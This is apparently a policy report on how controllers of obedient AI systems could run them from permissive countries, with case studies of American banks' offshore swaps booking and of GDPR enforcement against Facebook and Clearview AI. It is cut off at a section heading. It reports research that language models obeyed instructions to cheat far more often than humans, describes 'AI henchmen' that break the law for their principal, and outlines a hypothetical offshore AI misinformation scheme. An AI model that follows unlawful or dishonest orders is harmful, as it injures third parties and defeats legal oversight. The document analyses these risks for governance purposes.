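# Jurisdictional arbitrage in the use of obedient AI systems

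## What moves and what stays when an obedient AI is run from another country

Jurisdictional arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a more permissive country's law applies to it, while still enjoying its benefits at home or elsewhere. Shipowners do this when they register vessels in Panama or Liberia, as do people who hold their wealth through trusts and shell companies on small islands. Someone who wants to use artificial intelligence (AI) in a way their own country forbids may also be able to move the company, the servers or the whole operation abroad.

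The option of running an AI system from another country matters most when the system is obedient, meaning that it carries out the orders of the person or organisation controlling it (its controller) and does not refuse on legal or ethical grounds. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same thing under the name "AI henchmen", which are agents that act loyally for their principal (the lawyer's word for the person an agent works for) and break the law whenever doing so serves the principal's interests on balance. The paper contrasts these with agents that developers design to refuse illegal orders. A henchman would avoid offences that could get its principal into trouble, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But that caution depends entirely on the principal's exposure to punishment, so a henchman has no reason for it once its principal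 moves out of reach.

### From obedience to arbitrage

The argument that obedience invites arbitrage has four steps:

1. The AI system adds no refusal of its own.
2. So only the law on people restrains its use.
3. That law works only where a state has leverage, meaning something within its own territory that it can act on, such as assets, customers, staff or suppliers.
4. A controller can move the activity to a place where the states that object have no leverage.

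Experiments suggest that AI models refuse dishonest instructions less often than people do. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises work that Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants wrote instructions for a game in which reporting a higher die roll earns more money, and the researchers gave the instructions to human agents and to language models. When an instruction asked for outright cheating, the humans complied 42% of the time and the models 93%. In a tax-reporting game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The humans could earn a bonus for following the instructions, so many of them gave up money by refusing. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and the stakes were small, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular newer system. A finding that will probably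 hold for longer is that the most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own prompt, which does not help when the user wants the model to cheat.

The second step rests on the fact that laws are addressed to human beings, even when they regulate companies. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law of agency developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) treats this passage as central to their proposal. A bookkeeper whose employer orders false accounts may refuse out of conscience or because she can be prosecuted. An obedient AI system has neither reason to refuse. Still, the law is not the only constraint on a controller. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) observed that the most effective AI systems belonged to large firms with a reputation to lose, though he expected smaller and less constrained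 organisations to get hold of them. Suppliers can also refuse to deal with a controller.

Goldsmith (1998) points out in *Against Cyberanarchy* that the island of Tobago is free to enact a law to bind the whole world, but that in general a state can enforce its laws only against people who are present or hold assets in its territory, people it can get extradited, and people against whom foreign courts will enforce its judgments. States have no general duty to enforce each other's judgments and often decline when a judgment offends local policy. AI regulators face the same limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and rates sixteen as actionable by a single state, including licences for each deployment, checks on customers' identity and an off-switch. But that state has no authority over deployers and users outside its territory, and its rules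 bind foreign providers only when they sell or operate there.

Goldsmith was arguing against people who thought the internet could not be governed, but even he conceded that the ordinary tools of law would not definitively solve the problem of suppliers relocating to a safe haven. How serious that problem is depends on what relocates.

### Which parts can move

A company can easily change its legal home. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* cites Tesla and SpaceX, which reincorporated in Texas after it became easier to leave Delaware. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even easier to move, since anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware anywhere. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes moving models across jurisdictions as trivial and notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download,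 add to the legal difficulties.

A controller can leave the United States by renting servers abroad, without shipping anything, but an American company may still run the data centre. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value, rising to 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. These are rough estimates from public sources, and over half the projects had no identifiable operator. Richardson and colleagues also warn that a legal claim over a data centre is different from control of it.

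The controller is harder to move. Most people have a home, a family and a passport, and will not give them up to run an AI under laxer rules. Money crosses borders easily, but the customers who pay it may not, and its owner usually wants to spend it in a particular place. The people the activity affects stay where they are. For any scheme, it helps to ask which part gave the objecting state its leverage and whether that part moved.

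### Arbitrage, evasion and the ground between them

Arbitrage is arranging matters so that a law does not apply, while evasion is breaking a law that does apply and avoiding the consequences. Suppose a country bans a certain use of AI, and a citizen rents servers abroad and does it there. This is arbitrage if the ban covers only what happens on the country's territory. If the ban covers citizens wherever they act, the citizen has committed an offence, and escaping punishment would be evasion.

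*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses an existing word, "avoision", for conduct that complies with the letter of a law, runs contrary to its intent, and makes economic sense for whoever does it. The paper gives the example of a lawsuit against Google under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as measurements of faces. Google argued that the law did not apply because the conduct had taken place in the cloud and on remote servers. The court looked instead at the origin of the photographs, which Illinois residents had taken and uploaded through an Illinois internet address, and refused to dismiss the case. This was an early ruling in one lawsuit, but it shows the risk that a controller who believes in good faith that an arrangement is arbitrage will learn from a judge, years later, that the law applied all along.

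### What a state may do about conduct abroad

Lawyers divide a state's power, or jurisdiction, into three kinds. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) gives the definitions from the leading American summary of the subject. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, mainly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance.

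International law restricts enforcing rules abroad much more strictly than making rules about events there or judging them. The main precedent is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which an international court considered whether Turkey could try a French national over a fatal collision on the high seas. In *Extraterritoriality*, Kamminga (2020) reads the law since then as letting a state make rules about events abroad and judge them if it has a sufficient connection to them, but not enforce anything on another state's territory without that state's consent. A government can therefore outlaw what its citizens do on a server in Brazil and put them on trial for it, but it cannot send its own police to shut the server down without Brazil's consent.

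Connecting factors are the facts that bring conduct under a state's law. Kamminga describes territory as the traditional starting point and discusses five further principles, some much better established than others.

| Connecting factor | What links the state to the conduct | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The conduct, person or property is in the state | The traditional basis |
| Nationality of the actor | A citizen or company of the state acts abroad | Well established |
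| Nationality of the victim | Conduct abroad injures a citizen of the state | Long controversial, now more accepted for some serious crimes |
| Protection of the state | Conduct abroad threatens essential interests, as with coups or counterfeit currency | Accepted, but with ill-defined conditions |
| Universality | Anyone, anywhere, commits one of certain grave crimes such as genocide or torture | Limited to crimes that treaties or custom single out |
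| Effects | Conduct abroad has substantial effects in the state | Common in commercial cases, with no agreement on its exact content |

Moving to a permissive country does not by itself cancel other countries' laws, because several states can have a valid connection to one act. Goldsmith's example is a group of London reinsurers who agreed not to sell certain cover to American insurers. English law allowed the agreement, but the US Supreme Court still applied American competition law to them because of the effects in the United States.

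### Nussbaum's election example

Nussbaum illustrated offshore AI with the example of a firm that wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country. It plans to generate misinformation with a text model that has no built-in protections, and to sell the material to a party in the race. The firm's home country may forbid this, so a holding company based in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from a firm in Ireland. The training data come from a country with minimal privacy protection, the data centre is in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. The product is plausible, since the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that in experiments AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing. Nussbaum does not discuss the law of the countries he names, but the scheme's links to each country indicate who could act.

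Bermuda could regulate the holding company as its own national and freeze any assets the company keeps there. But Bermuda may have little reason to do so, since the harm falls on foreigners. The holding company may also keep almost nothing on the island, in which case losing it would cost the firm only the price of setting up another.

The Irish licensor is a better target, assuming it is a real business with staff and other customers. Ireland can give it orders and, as an EU member, also applies the EU AI Act. If the licensor runs the model on its own machines, it can cut off the Bermuda company at once. If it has handed over the weights, which is closer to what Nussbaum describes, cancelling the licence puts the Bermuda company in breach of contract but leaves it with a working copy.

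The country that supplied the data has, by assumption, no rule to enforce. Only Brazil can lawfully send officers to the data centre, but it would first have to know which customer was doing what, and after a raid the operation could restart elsewhere from a copy of the weights. If an American company ran the data centre, the United States could press that company too. Guernsey could freeze the profits once someone had traced them there. Payments in dollars might give the United States another claim to jurisdiction, although Ryngaert questions whether clearing a payment through an American bank is a strong enough link.

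The two remaining countries have the most at stake. One is the firm's home state, where its owners and managers presumably still live. Whether the state can act against them depends on how it wrote its ban. They would escape a ban that covers only the use of AI models within the country, but not one on commissioning such material anywhere. Under the broader ban, the Bermuda company and the Brazilian lease would only hide an offence.

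The neighbouring state has the strongest claim to make rules, because the campaign affects its territory and threatens its institutions. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a 1987 summary of the law, conduct abroad need only be intended to have a substantial effect, so even a failed campaign would count. Nearly everything the state might want to seize is abroad, except what belongs to the customer, which Nussbaum's chain does not hide. A political party has offices, candidates and bank accounts in the country where it is seeking votes, so the state could punish it for buying the material without asking any foreign government for help. If a rich sympathiser abroad paid for the campaign instead, the state would keep its right to legislate but have hardly anything left to enforce against.

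### What AI labour changes

A firm could always have done this without AI, by renting an office in a permissive country and filling it with writers. But it would have had to find people who knew the neighbour's language and politics, would move or work for a foreign employer, and would take part in something disreputable and keep quiet about it. Any of them could have refused, resigned or gone to the police.

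Obedient AI systems reduce the number of such people. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI henchmen would have no selfish reason to trade evidence for a lighter sentence, could have erasable memories, and could work remotely across jurisdictions behind software that hides who is running them. In his proposals, Nussbaum expected whistleblowers and journalists to expose the worst of offshore AI, as they have with offshore finance, but an operation with three employees has few potential whistleblowers.

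Inference Magazine argues that headquarters, management teams, shareholders and the need to do business in major markets tie firms to places, but that more of a firm's labour can move between data centres as AI systems do more of the work. It describes this as a general trend and expects equipment and practical know-how to keep some work in place for a while. Evidence of actual moves is scarce. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warned in March 2026 that developers might take their work to countries with fewer restrictions, but named none that had. Yew and colleagues, writing in 2025, found little documented avoision of the EU AI Act and relied on precedents from other fields.

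The claim also tends to understate a constraint on the controller. A firm that replaces staff with AI depends less on people and more on chips and electricity, which are concentrated in large buildings at known addresses. Inference Magazine itself expects the choice of location to depend on available computing power and cheap electricity as well as regulation. A controller who needs a large data centre has to deal with its operator, and perhaps with the operator's home government, though one running a small model on a few machines can avoid this.

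### Controllers still live somewhere

An obvious objection to this argument is that the controller is a person who can be arrested. A state may apply its criminal law to its own nationals abroad, and Kamminga reports that states increasingly do so for serious offences such as sexual abuse of children and human trafficking. Treaties against torture and the financing of terrorism also provide for this. A state could likewise make it a crime for its citizens to order specified uses of AI anywhere in the world. Most arbitrage by a controller who lives at home would then be plain evasion of the law, and the police could arrest the controller without a foreign government's permission.

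This is a good answer for people who stay in their home country, but it has gaps. The state must have passed such a law, and states differ in their willingness to do so. Kamminga describes Britain as long committed to a narrow view of extraterritorial jurisdiction and the United States as much readier to use it. Evidence may be on a foreign server that the police cannot search without the host country's consent. Foreign subsidiaries are also difficult to regulate because they have their own nationality. When the United States tried in 1982 to stop non-American firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 to penalise foreign firms for dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated, other governments protested and passed "blocking statutes" forbidding compliance. The United States eventually suspended enforcement.

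Controllers who were never citizens of the regulating state, or who have left it for good, face roughly the threat Goldsmith described for internet publishers, which is liability that becomes enforceable if they travel to that state or move assets there. Some people will find that intolerable, while others will be willing to stay away.

How much these gaps matter depends on the rule. Kerr, reviewing the book *Who Controls the Internet?* in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, wrote that successful regulation online depends partly on how much compliance a law needs to achieve its goal. A ban on AI-written product reviews works if most firms obey, and few owners would move abroad to avoid it. But a single controller in a permissive country can defeat a ban on using AI to help design a biological weapon.

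## Finance: American banks and the overseas swaps rules

In the 2010s American banks moved part of their swaps trade beyond the reach of new rules at home, and the regulator spent seven years deciding how to respond. A swap is a contract to exchange payments over a period, for example a fixed interest rate for one that follows the market. In a credit default swap, one party, often a bank, agrees to pay the other if a bond defaults, much as an insurer would.

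### Why the American rules reached abroad

In September 2008 the American insurer AIG nearly failed because of credit default swaps that a subsidiary had sold, largely through its London office. AIG had guaranteed the contracts, so the American parent was liable for the losses. The rescue took more than $112.5 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and nearly $70 billion from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. These figures come from *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013), in which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American swaps regulator, explained how far its rules would apply overseas.

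The CFTC's example of Bear Stearns is more relevant to what the banks did later. In 2007 the investment firm lent money to two failing hedge funds it had sponsored in the Cayman Islands, although it had no legal duty to support them. The CFTC concluded that a company might pay for a foreign affiliate's losses even without a guarantee, to protect its reputation or for other reasons.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, required swap dealers to register, keep records and report their trades. They also had to put standardised swaps through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties so that one default does not bring down others. Abroad, the swaps provisions applied only to activities with a "direct and significant connection" with American commerce or effect on it, or to conduct that broke CFTC rules against evasion. This is a form of the effects principle. In a Reuters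 investigation, *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, Levinson (2015) attributes the "direct and significant" wording to Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, and his staff, who wrote it to head off an amendment that would have left out the banks' overseas operations altogether.

### Removing the guarantee

Suppose a New York bank sells an interest rate swap to a German insurer through a subsidiary in London. When regulators were writing the early drafts of the guidance, the bank would almost certainly have guaranteed the swap, promising to pay the insurer if the subsidiary could not. The guidance treated that guarantee as the connection to the United States and put the subsidiary under many of the same rules as an American dealer.

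So the bank asks the insurer to sign a new contract without the guarantee. The price, the payments and the people involved can stay the same. But on paper the contract is now between two foreign companies with no American guarantor, so most of the CFTC's rules on how they trade no longer apply.

This works only if the client is foreign. ISDA's *Summer Reading* (2015), the industry trade association's reply to the Reuters investigation, says that any trade with a "US person" must comply with Dodd-Frank, even if an offshore affiliate makes it.

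The risk can still reach New York in several ways. The parent consolidates the subsidiary's accounts with its own, so the subsidiary's losses reduce the group's profits. In a crisis, the parent may rescue the subsidiary, as Bear Stearns tried to rescue its funds. Or the parent can take on the risk from the start by making a mirror-image swap with the subsidiary. Berkovitz (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule*, explains that the 2013 guidance treated a subsidiary that regularly passed its positions home in this way as a "conduit", subject to many of the rules for American dealers.

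The guidance also defined a guarantee broadly, to include other formal arrangements that supported the subsidiary's ability to pay. But according to Levinson, the banks seized on a footnote that counted only "explicit" promises of support. A former bank official told him that the banks' lead lobbyist, Edward Rosen, had wondered aloud on a 2012 call what would happen if they just stopped guaranteeing the trades. Rosen said the idea came up only after the CFTC had issued its final guidance.

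A bank's overseas affiliate could even use traders in New York for swaps with foreign clients without following American trading rules. In November 2013 CFTC staff advised that those rules applied to foreign dealers that regularly used people in the United States to arrange, negotiate or execute swaps, even when the client was foreign. Foreign dealers, including the American banks' overseas affiliates, protested. Twelve days after issuing the advice, the staff told registered foreign dealers that it would not enforce it for the time being, and it extended that promise for years. Citadel, an American trading firm, later told the CFTC that after the staff made this promise, dealers booked almost all their euro swaps with one another to non-American entities. Citadel said this pattern was consistent with deliberate avoidance but did not directly prove it.

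The banks' owners and managers, and possibly the traders, had therefore stayed where they were, and only the name of the company that signed the contract had changed.

### What Reuters found

By mid-2014, according to a derivatives lawyer whom Levinson quotes, the five biggest American banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts. Their monthly share of the market between dealers in euro interest rate swaps fell by nearly 90% between January 2013 and August 2014, from over $1 trillion to $125 billion. Some American swaps markets lost 95% of their trading volume in less than two years. The banks were trading as much as before, but their trades now appeared in the data as those of European banks.

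Some of the switching was openly one-sided. Bank of America told clients that from 25 November 2014 it would book all swaps in euros and sterling through its London affiliate, though a spokesman said the bank moved trades only for clients who wanted it to. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank, according to the fund's lawyer.

The banks had reasons besides avoiding the rules. Executives told Levinson that European exchanges were turning American banks away to stay out of the CFTC's jurisdiction, and that foreign clients were threatening to take their business elsewhere. ISDA added that foreign clients prefer a local counterparty because they then follow only one set of rules. These explanations are plausible, but they do not contradict the charge of arbitrage, because a London subsidiary would suit both a client who wants to avoid a second set of rules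 and a bank that wants to avoid American rules.

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a banking lobby, argued in a private memo that removing guarantees should count as reducing the risk to the United States, since the parent bank no longer had to pay. The prices clients paid suggest otherwise, because they hardly changed. A client who loses a claim on a large New York bank should want compensation, as one hedge fund lawyer told Levinson. Clients may have had too little bargaining power to get a discount, or they may have expected the parent to pay anyway. In the second case, the new contracts changed which law applied far more than they changed the risk.

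Levinson's account contains no proof that the banks broke the law. In this report's terms, they engaged in arbitrage rather than evasion. They also remained under some American oversight, since they still had to report overseas swaps to a central data store and the Federal Reserve supervised their operations worldwide.

### What the regulator did next

In May 2016 the CFTC changed the connecting factor for its rules on margin, the collateral that each side of an uncleared swap must hand over in case it defaults. Massad (2016), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad on the Cross-Border Application*, explained that the margin rule, or a comparable foreign one, would now apply to any swap dealer whose accounts an American parent consolidated, with or without a guarantee. This test is much harder to avoid, because a bank can easily delete a guarantee from a contract but has to give up control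 of a subsidiary to stop consolidating it.

The vote was 2 to 1, according to the CFTC's (2016) announcement. Giancarlo objected in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that the rule would make it harder for American banks to compete abroad. In October the commissioners voted unanimously to propose using the same test to decide which firms had to register as swap dealers, according to a second CFTC (2016) release. This would have closed much of the gap that the missing guarantees had opened, but the CFTC withdrew the proposal in January 2020, when it published a different one.

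The replacement passed in July 2020 by 3 votes to 2, as Mondaq's *CFTC finalizes new cross border swap rules but how much has changed* reports. Under the CFTC's *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020), a guarantee exists only if the client has a legal right to collect from an American person. A parent's promise to its own subsidiary to keep it solvent does not count. The CFTC acknowledged that such promises can carry risk back to the American financial system much as a guarantee does. It chose the narrower definition because it was simpler to apply, especially for clients, who would otherwise have to find out what a bank had agreed internally.

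The CFTC created the category of "significant risk subsidiary" to catch the most dangerous cases. It covers a large foreign subsidiary whose American parent group has more than $50 billion in assets, unless the Federal Reserve supervises the group or the host country has comparable capital and margin rules. When the CFTC proposed the category, it expected "few, if any" firms to fall into it.

Tarbert (2020), in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert*, defended the retreat, arguing that nearly all the G20 countries had by then adopted similar rules, that foreign finance ministers had complained about American overreach since 2012, and that the Federal Reserve already supervised the banks' subsidiaries. Berkovitz replied that Congress had relied on bank supervision alone before 2008 and that this approach had failed. He also cited trade data showing that, over a recent year, several American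 banks had booked more than 10% of their swaps with other banks through foreign subsidiaries, and in some cases close to 50%.

Tarbert's case is stronger than it would have been in 2013, because a bank gains less by booking a swap in London once London has similar rules. But the case depends on other countries keeping and enforcing those rules. The 2016 test depended less on that, because a subsidiary could follow foreign margin rules only if the CFTC had found them comparable.

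### Do banks generally move towards laxer rules?

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, looked for the same behaviour worldwide. They measured yearly changes, from 1996 to 2007, in the financial claims that banks from 26 countries held on residents of 120 others. They compared these changes with the strictness of each country's banking rules, using three international surveys of regulators. More money flowed out of countries with tighter limits on what banks could do and stricter capital rules, and less flowed in. Among 301 large banks, those from restrictive countries were also more likely to open a branch or subsidiary in a country with laxer rules.

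Governments could also be changing their rules in response to capital flows, which would produce the same correlation. Houston and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between countries and for growth opportunities, used instrumental variables, and tested whether changes in rules coincided with changes in flows. The result held each time, though they accept that these methods cannot remove the problem entirely.

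The study's data classify each claim by the bank's nationality and the borrower's residence, so the figures do not change if a New York bank books the same loan in London instead of at home. The study therefore misses manoeuvres like the removed guarantees and measures real changes in where banks send money. The link was also much stronger when the receiving country had an advanced economy and strong protection for property and creditors. Lax rules alone were not enough to attract large flows. If AI controllers behave similarly, many will want a country with reliable courts and electricity as well as permissive law, and such a country usually has more to lose from a dispute with its neighbours.

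Banks may also take more risk abroad when they cannot take it at home. In *When the cat's away the mice will play* (2013), Ongena, Popov and Udell studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks tended to have lower lending standards abroad when their home country restricted their activities more tightly and, to a lesser degree, when it set higher minimum capital requirements. But standards abroad also tended to be lower when the home banking market had low barriers to entry, which are a form of light regulation. The results therefore only partly support the idea that strict rules at home lead banks to take more risk abroad.

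*Bank Risk-Taking Abroad*, an earlier draft by Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011), explains the method. The researchers could not see which bank had lent to which firm, so they matched firms to the banks with branches in the same town. They then compared towns within one country, some served by banks from strictly regulated home countries and others by banks from lax ones, to avoid confusing the effect of home rules with differences between host countries. Using data on 136 banks and 13 countries, the draft found that lax regulation at home went with riskier lending abroad, the opposite of the later version's main finding. The two versions agree about barriers to entry, but their disagreement on the main question is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Houston and colleagues provide better evidence that activity moves towards laxer rules.

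### Accepting a foreign rulebook

One remedy is for a country to accept compliance with another country's rules in place of its own, provided both sets of rules achieve much the same result. The CFTC calls this substituted compliance and has relied on foreign regulators in a similar way since 1987. For the 2016 margin rule, it compared each element of the foreign rules with its own, looking mainly at outcomes, and considered whether the foreign country followed the international framework for margin. If the CFTC found the rules comparable, a dealer in that country could follow them instead of the American ones, to the extent the CFTC allowed.

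Recognition of foreign rules reduces arbitrage because a firm gains little by moving to a country with equally strict rules. It also addresses foreign governments' complaint that two regulators are regulating the same trade. But regulators need a common standard for comparing their rules. G20 leaders set one for swaps in 2009. By September 2019, sixteen member jurisdictions of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the reforms, had comprehensive margin rules in force.

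The regulator also has to be willing to refuse recognition. The 2013 guidance required foreign rules to be both comparable to the American ones and as comprehensive. The 2020 rule lets the CFTC approve them if "some or all" of the foreign standards are comparable or would produce comparable outcomes, and the CFTC can consider any factors it thinks appropriate. Berkovitz, who had voted for every earlier approval put to him, thought the CFTC would now find it very difficult to refuse a request. Recognition also does nothing about countries that have no relevant rules, and a controller looking for a haven would choose one of those.

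### Putting pressure on the haven

For such countries, finance has another remedy, which puts pressure on the government rather than the firm. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious gaps in their controls and have agreed to fix them under its monitoring. The listing carries no fine, but foreign banks and investors may examine business with the country more closely or avoid it, which gives its government a reason to reform. Research published by the International Monetary Fund estimates that capital inflows fall substantially after a listing.

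A similar list for AI would name countries that knowingly host operations harmful to people elsewhere. The United States already threatens states that tolerate evasion of its chip rules. But for a list to work, governments would have to agree on what a country must forbid, and the country would have to need something that others could withhold. With grey-listing, banks apply the pressure, and they have their own reasons to avoid dirty money. It is less clear who would shun a country for hosting a data centre. A list would also work better against a country with generally weak controls than against one where a single controller is working unnoticed.

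### What finance has that AI use may lack

Banks are comparatively easy to regulate across borders because they need permission to operate. Levinson reports that five banks accounted for 92% of an American derivatives market with a face value of $220 trillion. Each bank could lose its licence, and its supervisors knew where to find it. The controller of an obedient AI system, by contrast, may be a private person with a few rented machines and no licence.

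A bank needs a counterparty to trade a swap. Swaps also pass through clearing houses and exchanges, which can shut a firm out, as European exchanges did to American banks. A cloud company can likewise cut off a customer, but a controller with their own hardware can run an AI system without a cloud company.

The greatest difference between swaps and AI systems may be in the records kept. Levinson's investigation began when analysts noticed that hundreds of billions of dollars of trades were missing from market data. Dealers have to report their swaps, so Berkovitz could later measure how much business the banks were booking through foreign subsidiaries. Supervisors in different countries can also share their records on the same bank. No comparable general record exists of the orders that people give to AI systems. A controller who owns the server can delete the logs, and a foreign regulator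 may never learn that the operation exists. The licences and identity checks listed in *Beyond Training* would create some of these records, but only in the state that required them.

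## Data protection: Clearview AI and Facebook's change of contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018 and covers many companies outside the Union. Facebook responded much as the American banks had to the swaps rules. It changed which of its companies signed the contract with users, which put most of them outside the law's reach. Clearview AI, an American firm that sells face recognition to police forces, already had no European office. European regulators have fined it about €100 million and have apparently collected nothing.

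### How the GDPR reaches a company

Article 3 of the GDPR sets out when the law applies. Britain's First-tier Tribunal quoted its main provisions in *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023). One test is whether a company handles personal data "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the Union, such as a subsidiary. If it does, the law applies wherever the servers are and wherever the person whose data they hold lives. A company with a Dublin subsidiary cannot avoid the GDPR by moving that subsidiary's data to Virginia, and a Brazilian whose data the subsidiary handles has the same protection as an Irish person.

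The GDPR applies to a company with no establishment in the EU only when it handles data about people who are there, and only if the handling relates to offering them goods or services, whether or not they pay, or to monitoring their behaviour within the EU. Establishment is a territorial connecting factor, while the offering and monitoring tests are closer to the effects principle, because the company can be entirely abroad. The EU AI Act adds a wider test, based on the use of an AI system's output in the EU. Britain kept a nearly identical law, the UK GDPR, after it left the EU.

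### Facebook changes the contract

Facebook set up an Irish subsidiary in 2008 and benefited from Ireland's low corporate tax, according to AAP's *Facebook user terms limit EU privacy law* (2018). All Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with this subsidiary. Ingram (2018), in *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach of new EU*, calculated that the GDPR would therefore have protected almost 1.9 billion people, most of whom had no other connection with Europe.

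Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms so that only its European users would have a contract with the Irish company. About 1.5 billion people in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America became customers of Facebook Inc. in California.

| Where the user lived | Contract before | Contract after | Link to the GDPR after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Facebook Ireland | Facebook Ireland | Irish establishment, and services offered to people in the Union |
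| Africa, Asia, Australia, Latin America | Facebook Ireland | Facebook Inc. | None, if the Irish company no longer handled their data |
| United States and Canada | Facebook Inc. | Facebook Inc. | None |

Establishment was the only connecting factor for the users in the middle row, and Facebook could remove it by changing its terms of service. The same change would not have worked for a user in Paris, because even with a Californian contract she would still have been a person in the Union to whom Facebook was offering a service.

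The contract alone does not decide whether the GDPR applies, because Article 3 refers to an establishment's activities. If staff in Dublin had continued to manage a Kenyan user's data, she could have argued that the GDPR still protected her. But according to Benton's *Facebook moves 1.5 billion users out of reach of new European privacy*, which summarizes a *Guardian* report, Facebook also moved responsibility for these users to its main offices in California, and American law replaced Irish law.

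Facebook told reporters that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, whichever company a user had a contract with. MercoPress (2018) quotes a narrower explanation from Stephen Deadman, a Facebook executive, who said that European law had specific rules on terms and data policies and that Facebook had incorporated them for EU users. Both statements may have been true at the time, but a company can withdraw a voluntary policy, and no European regulator can fine it for doing so. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had promised only to follow the EU's GDPR "in spirit" worldwide. Moving the users greatly reduced the number of people whose treatment could lead to a GDPR fine, though the maximum fine remained 4% of the company's global turnover.

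This was pure arbitrage, since Facebook did it openly and kept both its users and its Irish business. The EU also had less reason to object than the American swaps regulator. Losses on swaps that a bank moved to London could still come back to New York, but the users whose contracts Facebook moved did not live in Europe. The GDPR would have protected them only because Facebook had put a subsidiary in Ireland ten years earlier. Their own governments had some leverage, because Facebook wanted their citizens as users, and could pass privacy laws, but until they did, the change had little downside for Facebook.

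### Clearview's database

Clearview is a Delaware company with its main place of business in New York and its servers in Virginia, so it did not have to move anything to be based outside Britain and the EU. The First-tier Tribunal found that it had no establishment, servers or current clients in Britain, and no establishment or clients in the EU.

Clearview AI's programs search the public internet for pictures of faces and copy them, along with details such as the web address and the name on a social media profile. An algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers and stores similar faces close together. A client, typically a police force, uploads a photograph of someone it wants to identify. The system compares that face with the stored ones and returns up to 120 likely matches, with links to the pages they came from. The client may be able to work out the person's name, job, friends and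 whereabouts from those pages.

The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022. Foo and Marchandon reported for Reuters in October 2025 that Clearview put the figure at more than 60 billion. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that the database must include images of British residents. Clearview had also offered British law enforcement and government bodies a trial of the service between June 2019 and March 2020, during which they ran 721 searches.

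The people in the pictures are therefore the only lasting link with Europe. A regulator has good grounds to base a rule on that link but would find it hard to enforce the rule, because having a person's face in the database doesn't give the state any assets to seize.

### The fines and the British appeal

Regulators in France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU data collection*. The British fine was £7,552,800, or about €9 million at the time, so the fines from the four EU regulators total about €90 million.

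The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also ordered Clearview to delete its data on people in the UK, as National Law Review's *UK Court Blocks UK ICO Fine and Enforcement Against Clearview AI* (2023) reports. Clearview appealed, and more than four years later the courts are still considering whether the ICO had the power to act.

| Date | Body | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2022 | ICO | Issues the fine and the deletion order |
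| 17 October 2023 | First-tier Tribunal | Rules that the ICO had no jurisdiction |
| 6 October 2025 | Upper Tribunal | Reverses that ruling and sends the case back for a decision on whether Clearview broke the law |
| 19 December 2025 | ICO | Announces that Clearview has permission to appeal again |
| 19–21 October 2026 | Court of Appeal | Hears the appeal |

The Court of Appeal had apparently not given judgment by early December 2026.

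### Who is doing the monitoring?

Clearview had no British establishment and offered no services to British residents, so the ICO could rely only on the monitoring test. Clearview replied that it merely collects and sorts pictures, and that its clients, if anyone, are the ones monitoring behaviour.

The First-tier Tribunal accepted the first half of this argument. It regarded turning faces into numbers as a mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about what a person does. But Article 3 covers handling of data that is "related to" monitoring, and Clearview built the database only for its clients' searches. The tribunal added that, on Clearview's reading, a company could avoid the law by splitting data collection and monitoring between two firms.

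The Upper Tribunal's ruling in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) is more important and went further. The three judges held that automatically collecting and sorting data so that someone can profile people later can itself be monitoring. They agreed with the ICO's comparison to a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby and is therefore monitoring its guests, even if nobody ever watches the recording.

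This matters for schemes like Nussbaum's election example, in which the data, the model and the operation belong to different companies in different countries. If a law covers only the firm that commits the final act, it may not apply to that firm's suppliers. The words "related to" extend the law to suppliers whose work is closely enough connected with that act, but courts then have to decide how close the connection must be.

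### The argument about foreign police

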